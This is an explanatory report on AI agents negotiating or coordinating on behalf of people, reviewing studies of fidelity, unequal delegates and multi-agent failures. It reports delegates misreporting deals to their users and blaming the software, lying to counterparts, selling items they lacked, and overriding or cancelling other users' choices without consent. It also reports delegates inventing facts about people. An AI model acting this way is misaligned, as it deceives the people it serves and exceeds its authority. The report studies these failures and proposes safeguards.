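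Jarrett and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine, covering 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants. They replaced only the step in which people criticise the draft statement. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write each person's critique from that person's opinion on the question and their opinions and critiques on other questions. They then tested the models on people who were not in the training data, replacing either one member of a group or all of them.

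The models' critiques led to revised statements with clearly different payoffs when the models lacked the extra training, but with the training the payoffs changed little or not at all. Models given only a person's demographic details predicted critiques much less well than those given the person's earlier writing. Model size also mattered. When one participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, the small trained model simply agreed with the draft, while the larger one kept the objection.

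These results don't transfer easily to a dispute. Another model estimated the payoffs, so nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed what the AI had written for them. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, so a poor representative could seem adequate only because the mediator ignored it. In a dispute between two parties, there is no majority to offset a delegate's mistake.

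A delegate also fails the test if it does better than its person would have. A short-tempered buyer might walk away from a good offer, and a delegate that accepted it would fail. That makes sense for simulating group decisions, the purpose for which Jarrett and colleagues trained their models; they don't advocate using them in place of accountable people. A delegate that bargains for a client should share the client's view of which deals are good, but it needn't copy the client's bargaining habits.

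Those habits can differ a great deal between people and models. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), people walked away from 13% of jersey disputes. Simulated disputes ended that way 53% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and never with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old, and neither worked from a real person's mandate. An operator should still check when a delegate walks away, since one that never does gives the other side little reason to concede.

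### What the delegate assumes when its person says little

No interview covers everything, so the delegate has to fill the gaps with assumptions about what people usually want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a weighted average:

delegate's estimate = λ × the person's true preference + (1 − λ) × the AI's prior assumption

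The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the person reveals more. Suppose the AI assumes that a refund is worth 57 points to any buyer, but this buyer mostly wants the bad review removed and values the refund at 20. If λ is 0.6, the delegate will treat the refund as worth about 35. The error is largest for people with unusual wishes who say little about them.

In the model, explaining your preferences to a delegate takes effort, and the group's decision is the average of what the delegates report. Two people whose preferences fall on opposite sides of the AI's assumption reveal more than two people on the same side, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision further from their own preference. People with similar preferences can save effort by relying on each other. This is mildly encouraging for disputes, since opponents have a reason to brief their delegates properly.

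Two people never get a better decision overall by using delegates than by taking part directly, though delegates may still be worthwhile if taking part is a burden. But one party can gain. Suppose the buyer wants a 100% refund, the seller wants to pay nothing, and the AI treats 60% as normal. If λ is 0.5 for both, the buyer's delegate reports 80% and the seller's reports 30%. The average is 55%, compared with 50% if both had spoken for themselves. Real delegates bargain instead of having their reports averaged, but two copies of the same model may well share an assumption that favours one side.

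### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents join group discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. It can then join new discussions on its own, write an opinion as its user, and write and rank candidate statements for the group. This way of drafting statements did well in the developers' comparison of methods. Users can also ask for a new interview on a particular topic. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed the site when it had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

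On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions within a discussion averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when agents wrote them after a fresh interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't specific to one model.

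Longer profiles didn't help, and the agents that had them gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the others in the same discussion (a correlation of 0.15). Both results fit Chen and colleagues' account, in which a delegate falls back on its own assumptions when it knows little about its person's view of the issue. Ten minutes of questions about this dispute would probably help the jersey buyer's delegate more than years of stored chats.

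The evidence is indirect, though, because an opinion's distinctiveness doesn't show whether it is right. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have stronger views to begin with.

Users could edit or withdraw anything their agent had written. Each week the site emailed them the recent action by their agent that an AI judged most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but there was no way to distinguish them from people who never looked, so silence should never count as approval in a dispute.

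Correcting an agent usually updated its memory but didn't change the opinions it had already posted elsewhere. The site also didn't ask users whether the agent had made a mistake or they had changed their minds. A delegate in a dispute should ask, because if it misread the buyer, it may have to withdraw an offer that the seller is already considering. Earlier offers were at least faithful when the delegate made them if the buyer has since changed their mind.

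Low and colleagues leave open whether people still change their views when agents deliberate for them. Reading the group's final statement may influence someone, but they have missed the exchange that led to it. The KODIS researchers asked each participant after the dispute to rank the other party's priorities, and an operator could ask the same before approval. A buyer who can't say what matters most to the seller should read the seller's account before deciding.

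### When the person stays involved

If absence causes these problems, keeping the person in touch with the delegate throughout might fix them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this contact in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, running 11,200 negotiations with eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The seven games included selling a car or a bicycle, splitting $100, agreeing on a contractor's pay and dividing camping supplies.

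In the basic condition, each delegate had only a written description of what its user wanted. In the other conditions, one delegate had no description and had to learn what its user wanted from the user. GPT-5.6 Terra played this user, who could give instructions at the start, answer questions, and approve or reject the deal. Some users took part fully. Others took part only at the start, or gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

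| User's involvement | Change in payout | Delegate misleads its user | Misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Neutral replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Instructions at the start, then neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An involved user got a better deal on average, and about half of the gain came from the opening instructions. But the gain depended heavily on the game. Payouts rose by about 36% in one game about a single price, but by only 12% and 1% in two others, the bicycle sale and the car sale. Payouts did not change significantly in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of items. The jersey dispute is more like those two, because a good deal depends on finding trades as well as on holding firm.

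Delegates with a user also bargained harder. They conceded in smaller steps and presented a flexible wish as a fixed condition in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% for delegates without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the delegate told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Misstating a wish in this way had little relation to the payout, and in a dispute it could end talks the person wanted to continue.

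Misconduct towards the other side was mostly false statements about the negotiation so far, with some invented urgency and offers of things outside its scope. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase. The most common misconduct towards users was misreporting. In one game, the other side offered a delegate's user two hats. The delegate reported an offer of two hats and a ball, and the user told it to accept. The software then displayed the real terms for approval. The delegate blamed the system for the discrepancy, but the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

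The models varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misleading its user in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 20 negotiations. Misconduct was almost uncorrelated with payout, so a good settlement doesn't show that the delegate reported honestly.

In a further test with four of the models, removing the approval step cut the share of negotiations in which delegates misled their users from 13.4% to 4.3%. A delegate that never has to present a deal has fewer chances to misreport one, but approval is still worth keeping because without it users are bound by terms they haven't seen. Letting users read the whole negotiation didn't reduce that rate (13.9%). The hats example suggests a better safeguard, which is to have the software, rather than the delegate, display the terms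 that the user approves.

### A fidelity check

Before the negotiation starts, the operator can test whether the delegate and its person would choose the same deals.

1. Pick five to eight possible outcomes that involve real trade-offs, and include "no deal".
2. Ask the person to rank them, without showing them the delegate's ranking or any points.
3. Give the mandate to a fresh copy of the delegate and ask it to rank the same outcomes. Repeat this several times with the list in a different order.
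4. Compare the two rankings pair by pair, and ask the person about each disagreement.
5. Correct the mandate and repeat the check with new outcomes.

Suppose a buyer and their delegate give these rankings:

| Outcome | Points in the mandate | Delegate's rank | Buyer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, buyer's review removed, seller apologises | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed, seller apologises | 57.5 | 2 | 2 |
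| No refund, seller's review removed, seller apologises | 43 | 3 | 5 |
| Partial refund, buyer's review removed, no apology | 28.5 | 4 | 3 |
| No deal | 14 | 5 | 4 |

Five outcomes make ten pairs, and the rankings agree on eight of them. A standard score for this, Kendall's tau, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of pairs:

(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and random rankings average 0. With five outcomes, a random ranking would agree on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time. With eight outcomes, it would agree on at least 23 of the 28 pairs less than 2% of the time, so the longer list is a much better test.

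Where the delegate and the buyer disagree matters more than the score. Here the delegate prefers a deal without a refund to no deal, while the buyer would rather walk away, perhaps to complain to their card company. The delegate applied the mandate correctly, but the points were misleading because adding them up allows an apology and a deleted review to make up for the missing money. Adding the line "Refuse any deal without a refund" fixes this and moves ten packages from those the delegate must ask about to those it must refuse.

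People don't always rank the same outcomes the same way twice, so the buyer should rank them again a day later. If the buyer's two rankings agree on only 80% of pairs, a delegate that agrees with the first ranking on that many is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

To see how the delegate behaves under pressure, which ranking deals doesn't show, the operator can have it negotiate several times with a simulated seller. The operator can then show the buyer the resulting deals mixed with others, without saying which are which. If the buyer would reject most of the delegate's deals, the mandate needs more work before the real seller sees an offer.

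## When one party's delegate is stronger than the other's

A delegate can be loyal and understand exactly what its person wants, yet still bargain badly. If the seller in the jersey dispute has the better delegate, the buyer may get only a partial refund when a delegate as good as the seller's would have won a full one.

### Project Deal

The best evidence involving real people comes from *Project Deal*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. For a week, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had $100 to spend and gave an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to exchange the goods.

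Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey. Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, so nobody lost money because the other side had a stronger model.

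Many items sold in more than one market, which allowed Anthropic to compare prices for the same item.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

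The two price effects almost cancel out when both sides have the same model. On these estimates, and assuming the effects add together, an item that sells for $20 between two Haiku agents would sell for $20.23 between two Opus agents, $22.68 if only the seller had Opus, and $17.55 if only the buyer did. Prices therefore seem to depend much more on the mismatch between the models than on how good the models are.

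The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning balanced and each end meaning unfair to one side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. If one end meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, deals unfair to Haiku buyers and to Haiku sellers would cancel out in the average. But satisfaction didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.378).

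Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results (p = 0.345). This test is weak because, even if two in three people truly preferred the stronger model's results, a test with 28 people would detect that preference less than 40% of the time.

Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Anthropic found no significant effect after adjusting for that, and buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

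The market was friendly. Its participants were volunteers who worked together, and one of them told Claude it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler". A disputant faces someone who wants to win, so the gap between strong and weak delegates could be wider in a dispute. Anthropic also warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good trading partners, which is a different skill from bargaining with a fixed opponent.

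Instructions may matter more when a user is willing to cheat. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with newer models, including GPT-5.5. When agents were told to exploit other traders, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items the agents never had.

### Tests on other models

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now old, in bargaining over cars, electronics and property. DeepSeek-R1 served as the strong delegate, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weak delegate paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weak delegate received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same.

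The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably account for much of the result.

Some delegates also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 2.7% and 0.5% for o3. Other buyers' delegates paid more than the list price, often after revealing their budget to the seller.

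Delegates with the highest budgets got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the lowest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a large discount. Still, it seems prudent to give a delegate a spending limit below the buyer's real one and require approval for anything higher.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models, though not on today's strongest. A buyer and a seller bargained over a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how high demand was. Delegates using the weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest group. Therefore, it is mostly weak models that break limits of this kind, especially those that don't reason before answering.

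The stronger models still took more from the weaker ones. The table shows the buyer's share of the total profit when two OpenAI models bargained.

| | Seller has GPT-5.2 | Seller has GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer has GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini as either buyer or seller. Upgrading the buyer's delegate from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained the buyer 10.4 points against a weak seller delegate but only 2.7 points against a strong one.

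Across companies, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it bargained. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's top model in the test, yet as a seller it kept only 27.3% of the profit against the top models of OpenAI and Google. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to bargain outperformed models up to 30 times its size. Results also depended on whether a model was buying or selling. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, captured more of the gains as sellers than as buyers, whereas in Liang and Xu's game buyers got slightly more than half on average.

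### What stronger delegates do differently

Much of the advantage seems to come from asking for more and conceding later. In Project Deal, Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several people bid, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini when selling. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did best against other companies' models, opened by asking for 82% to 92% of the profit.

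Opening offers can affect the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports that three older Gemini models paid $5 to $15 more on average for a camera when the seller's first price was raised from $520 to $550.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents can mostly work out what the other side wants but make little use of it. A delegate that holds firm may therefore win its person a larger share and still miss a trade, such as a refund for a review.

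Some delegates lose track of which party they represent. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, recorded more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, mostly customers and sellers. In one, the customer's agent in a hotel booking began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. This kind of lapse happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and was more common among customers' agents than sellers'. It typically began around the eighth turn.

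Telling the agent to represent only the customer didn't reliably prevent this. Requiring it to state its role in every message worked better, though the GPT and Claude models tested still lapsed in 9% of conversations. An operator can easily add this requirement.

### Why the weaker side rarely notices

Letting people approve or reject a deal protects them from deals that are worse than walking away, but does little to protect them from mediocre ones. Suppose the jersey buyer's delegate negotiates a partial refund, the removal of both reviews and an apology from the seller. The buyer approves this deal because it is worth 57.5 points to them, compared with 14 for walking away. A better delegate might have won a deal with a full refund, worth 70 points, but the buyer never sees that deal.

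Even a buyer who suspected a problem would have trouble proving it, because the same delegate gets different results from one negotiation to the next. Anthropic used 782 sales, many of them repeat sales of the same items, to estimate price differences of about $2.50. Counting settlements doesn't help either, because 93% of conversations in the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues ended in a completed transaction, including many in which an agent had switched sides.

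An operator can check for a mismatch before the real negotiation by swapping the two delegates' models while keeping each side's mandate the same. Liang and Xu did this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The buyer's share was 54.3% when Gemini represented the buyer and 43.0% when GPT-5.2 did, so Gemini was the stronger bargainer in that game.

In the jersey dispute, the operator would compare the buyer's average points under the two arrangements. If the points vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15, about 35 simulated negotiations of each arrangement give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability takes about 140 of each.

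### The comparison with lawyers

People with money have always been able to hire better lawyers, so unequal delegates are not a new kind of unfairness. But a client can ask about a lawyer's record, get a second opinion and complain to a professional body, while someone using a chatbot usually has fewer ways to judge it or seek redress.

Good lawyers are also scarce, and a retailer wouldn't assign its best one to a $75 refund. But it could put a strong model on every refund dispute at once and adjust the model's instructions as results came in, whereas each customer might negotiate only once.

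But few people would hire a lawyer for a $75 dispute. Without a delegate, they would have to argue with the retailer's delegate themselves or give up. Even a weak delegate that loses to a stronger one could leave them better off. The experiments above don't show whether it would, because they compare delegates with each other and not with people negotiating alone.

### Making the delegates equal

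The simplest remedy is to use the same model on both sides. The Project Deal estimates suggest that this would remove most of the price advantage, but the split may still be unequal. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain against a copy of itself, the buyer's share was 38% with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. The choice of model therefore partly determines which party does better. Before choosing one, the operator should test each candidate against itself on similar disputes, with the roles and mandates the parties will have.

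Different mandates can also make otherwise equal delegates unequal. Liang and Xu's prompts specified how much each side would lose by waiting. In the negotiations between OpenAI models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer lost more by waiting to about 67% when the seller did. Asking both parties the same questions in an intake interview would help, but a party could still have a stronger model write their answers. Equal delegates also require a party who already pays for a better one to give it up.

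A court or marketplace could supply both delegates. This would help people who can't afford a good one, and the supplier could test the delegates thoroughly on its own kind of dispute. But somebody has to pay, and both parties have to trust the supplier with the worst terms they would accept. That is harder if the supplier is a marketplace that depends on its sellers. If parties could still bring their own delegates, those with better ones would do so and the inequality would return, but forbidding this would take away their choice of representative. One compromise is a right to match, under which either party may use the same model as the other at the court's or marketplace's expense.

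A much cheaper option is for each party to disclose which model it uses and whether anyone has trained or equipped it specially for bargaining. The model's name alone is a poor guide to its strength, because a small specialised model can do well. Disclosure also doesn't make a weak delegate stronger, and the stronger side learns from it that it can hold out. Disclosure is most useful together with a right to match, because a party has to know about a mismatch before it can ask for an equal delegate.

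Disclosing that a delegate is an AI may also disadvantage the party it represents when the other party negotiates in person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites experiments in which people were less generous to AI counterparts, and others suggesting that people respond better when they know a human benefits from the AI's earnings. A delegate should therefore disclose both that it is an AI and whom it represents.

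### Checking the deal

Each party's own software can check a proposed deal against that party's limit. This takes little computation and keeps the limit private, and it would have stopped the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's tests. However, it doesn't show whether a better deal was available.

A neutral program that has both parties' points can also find changes that improve a deal for both. Suppose the delegates agree on a partial refund with both reviews left up and no apologies. The program would find that adding two apologies raises the buyer's score from 42.5 to 55.5 and the seller's from 35.15 to 50.25, and few people would object to it suggesting them.

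But such a program would also pass a package worth 100 points to the buyer and 15.1 to the seller, because no other package is better for both. To catch lopsided deals, the operator needs a rule, such as flagging any deal whose Nash product is less than half the highest available. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero points to each party, this package has a Nash product of 100 × 15.1 = 1,510 against a maximum of 4,277, so the rule would flag it. However, the parties may disagree about the rule, and they have to give their priorities to a third party, so the checker starts to resemble a shared mediator.

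Asking another AI to judge the deal is less reliable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Judging a settlement is a different task, but an AI checker could well overlook a weak delegate's error for the same reason.

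The parties can also use a system in which the language model doesn't set the offers. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes one in which a fixed procedure calculates every offer and the model, if used at all, only writes the messages. If both parties used the same procedure, a more capable model couldn't win a better price by choosing better offers. The drawback is that a formula for concessions is rigid and won't produce other kinds of offers, such as store credit.

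When Liang and Xu banned conversation and limited delegates to numerical offers, the differences between providers largely remained, because the models still chose the numbers.

### Two delegates from one provider

Two delegates from the same company share their training, even if they run as separate instances. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it wants the model to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Two Claude delegates might therefore deal with each other more honestly, though they may also share assumptions about what counts as a normal refund.

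Shared mistakes are a more concrete problem. When lawyers negotiate, each has a reason to catch the other's errors, but two delegates that make the same error won't object to it. Suppose each delegate misreads the shop's return policy in 10% of disputes. If their errors are independent, both misread it in only 1% of disputes. If they always make the same errors, both misread it in 10%.

Using two providers offers limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Sharing a provider raised the rate by only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting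 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These results come from quizzes and forecasts, so the rate of shared errors in negotiations could be quite different.

Copies of a model may also give in to each other too easily. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede early, but only as a candidate explanation. In Project Deal, for example, one Claude agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude".

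In Liang and Xu's experiment, pairs of the same model reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, while top models from different companies did so every time. The same-model pairs also took about three rounds on average, when economic theory predicted 1.25. These results don't show that copies are unusually soft on each other. However, walking away earned nothing in that game, so it can't show whether two copies would settle when one party ought to walk away.

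*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to choose the same action. This helps when their interests coincide but hurts when they need to take different roles. In a dispute, both delegates might wait for the other to make the first concession, or both might propose splitting the difference before either looks for a trade. The operator can reduce the first risk by deciding in advance which delegate goes first.

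A person should check the facts that both delegates accept, such as what the listing said and what the return policy allows. The delegates will argue about the disputed facts anyway, but neither has any reason to question a mistake they share.

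## One agent for everyone against one agent each on the same task

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) most directly compares a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them, with a team in which each user has a delegate. Both were given the same tasks across 77 scenarios and five models, and the coordinator usually did better. Tests that only set one delegate against another can't show whether the parties would have done better with a single agent acting for both.

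### Four tasks and three arrangements

In every scenario, the users' requests competed for something limited.

| Task | Users | What they shared | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 4, 8 or 16 researchers | An overnight budget too small for all their jobs | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan |
| Software release | 4 people, each wanting a change released | One or two machines that had to test every change before a deadline | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible plan |
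| Clinic | 17 to 52 callers | A fully booked calendar | The urgent patient gets a slot in time, and whoever gave it up gets another |
| Group order or booking | 4, 8 or 16 people | A meal or trip with a fixed total cost | The group honours one person's particular request |

In one budget scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of computing but had 100 million to share. Nadia needed her tests for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa said her jobs could wait until Friday. The agents had to infer from remarks like these whose work mattered most.

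The delegates could message each other in only some of the teams. The table compares the coordinator with those teams, and each figure is a percentage of the best achievable result.

| | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: delegates | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, each caller gives all the facts | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
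| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group order or booking | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

In a typical scattered case, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone a routine blood test. His daughter later calls about her inhaler, reaches a different delegate, and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. The two drugs interact, so he needs the test that day. When each caller gave all the facts, GPT-5.6 Sol's delegates handled 92.8% of urgent patients successfully, close to its coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts were scattered across calls, the delegates succeeded with 56.9% and the coordinator with 92.6%.

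Without messages, delegates reached 7% of the best result on the computing budget with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, silent delegates did at least as well as talking ones for four of the five models. With Opus 5 they did clearly better, scoring 81.0% compared with 69.5% on the runs that both completed. All the clinic's delegates could read and add to shared patient notes, which may have made most messages unnecessary. Two delegates in a dispute might likewise benefit more from a shared record of the current offers than from a longer chat.

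### Where the delegates went wrong

Delegates can work badly together even when they have the same goal. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together had a success rate 30% lower on average than a single agent with the same total workload. It lists three kinds of failure: vague or badly timed messages, broken commitments, and wrong expectations about what the other agent was doing.

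In the computing task, the share of delegates that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 as teams grew from four to sixteen delegates. The larger teams' lower scores were associated with this inaction, late starts and especially resources used on jobs that never finished. No delegate was responsible for deciding which jobs to drop. The software teams had a similar problem. They released the more important change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

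Delegates often had the right information and still failed the patient. In the scattered clinic cases, when Opus 5's delegates failed an urgent patient, at least one delegate had every relevant fact by the end 80% of the time. The delegates often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's delegates more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list.

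Group orders failed in a different way, because the delegates all worked at the same time:

1. One person's delegate sends the others a message with that person's request.
2. The delegate that controls the order is in the middle of a turn, so the message waits.
3. That delegate places the order.
4. The message appears at the start of its next turn, when it is too late.

The delegate that completed an order or booking had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Groups honoured 56% to 68% of the requests that were in view and 19% to 36% of those that were not. Unread messages therefore explain much, but not all, of the failure to honour requests.

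Delegates also overrode other people's choices. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease and asks the group not to spend its $92 budget on a certified gluten-free main course for him. He wants two gluten-free side dishes, which would bring the total to $91.90. Removing a side or adding the main course would override his request, even if the aim was to help him. At least one override happened in 65% to 77% of group orders and bookings, depending on the model.

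In the computing task, GPT and Qwen delegates cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 delegates did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 delegates never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its delegates act in ways the affected users would object to.

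Finally, delegates invented facts about people. Opus 5 delegates made at least one unsupported claim about somebody's wishes, health or circumstances in 58% of group orders and bookings, and Sonnet 5 delegates did so in 53%. Another copy of Opus 5 identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its labels against human judgement. They also did not establish that overrides or inventions caused the lower success rates. Either could still do harm in a dispute. For example, if the buyer's delegate tells the seller that the buyer would be happy with half, it has made a concession that the buyer never authorised.

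### What helped

The most successful remedy was to instruct the clinic's delegates to find urgent patients an appointment that day instead of offering an alternative, to act on information about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the delegates' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator using the same model. With Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

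The result shows that instructions can matter more than the choice of arrangement, so an operator should try improving the delegates' instructions before replacing the delegates with a coordinator. But the coordinator did not receive the instructions given to the delegates, and might also have improved with them, so the result doesn't show that separate delegates are better when both arrangements have equally good instructions.

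The researchers reran group-order cases in which the delegates had failed, with and without changes to the ordering software. The table shows how often the group honoured the request in the reruns.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody may place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
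| The same, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's delegate | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row matters because many failures disappeared on a second try with nothing changed. Blocking the order until the delegate placing it had read every message still helped a lot. Giving one delegate sole control over placing the order did not, because that delegate could still act too early.

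Written house rules told delegates to consult everybody before ordering and to leave other people's items alone, but they were less effective than the software block. With the rules, the share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5's delegates and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5's, but both remained well below the coordinator. When delegates overrode another user's items, more than 90% of the time they still did so before that user's delegate had sent any message. Liu likewise found that, with single delegates, software prevented unapproved agreements more reliably than a list of duties did.

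In the computing task, adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the team's size and the lead's powers and instructions. Teams of four or eight with a lead that ranked jobs strictly by value scored higher than the coordinator. The researchers again gave different instructions, telling the lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and the coordinator to "do your best for everyone".

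A lead without such guidance could make things worse. In the hardest software scenario, adding one lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Telling Opus 5's delegates the release manager's order of priority, without adding a lead, raised their score to 97%. Sonnet 5's delegates reached 95% when they were told the order and also had to drop the last change on the list. These two results come from only five runs each, but they suggest the teams mainly lacked a decision about priorities.

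### Applying the results to a dispute

The scores for computing and software depend on values that the researchers assigned to each job. When they tried 1,000 other sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the coordinator won in almost the same scenarios. The exact values therefore make little difference, but the order does. A release manager can decide which change matters most, but the buyer and the seller disagree about the order, and nobody has the authority to set it for them.

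Scoring by the group's total also favours a coordinator, which sees every request and can sacrifice one user's wishes for the others'. A delegate that puts its own user first may lower the total while doing what that user wants. The group orders avoid this problem because success meant honouring one person's request, and the coordinator still did about twice as well. But some of those requests were generous, such as paying more than an even share of a trip so that others could pay less. The buyer's request in the jersey dispute will be harder for the seller to accept.

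None of the users were adversaries. Rosa volunteered that her jobs could wait, which a disputant would have good reason to hide. The clinic's delegates were even less like advocates, because their instructions described them as desks of the same clinic and told them to give slots to the patients with the greatest clinical need. The researchers also selected the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This ensured the task was feasible for one agent but probably widened the coordinator's advantage.

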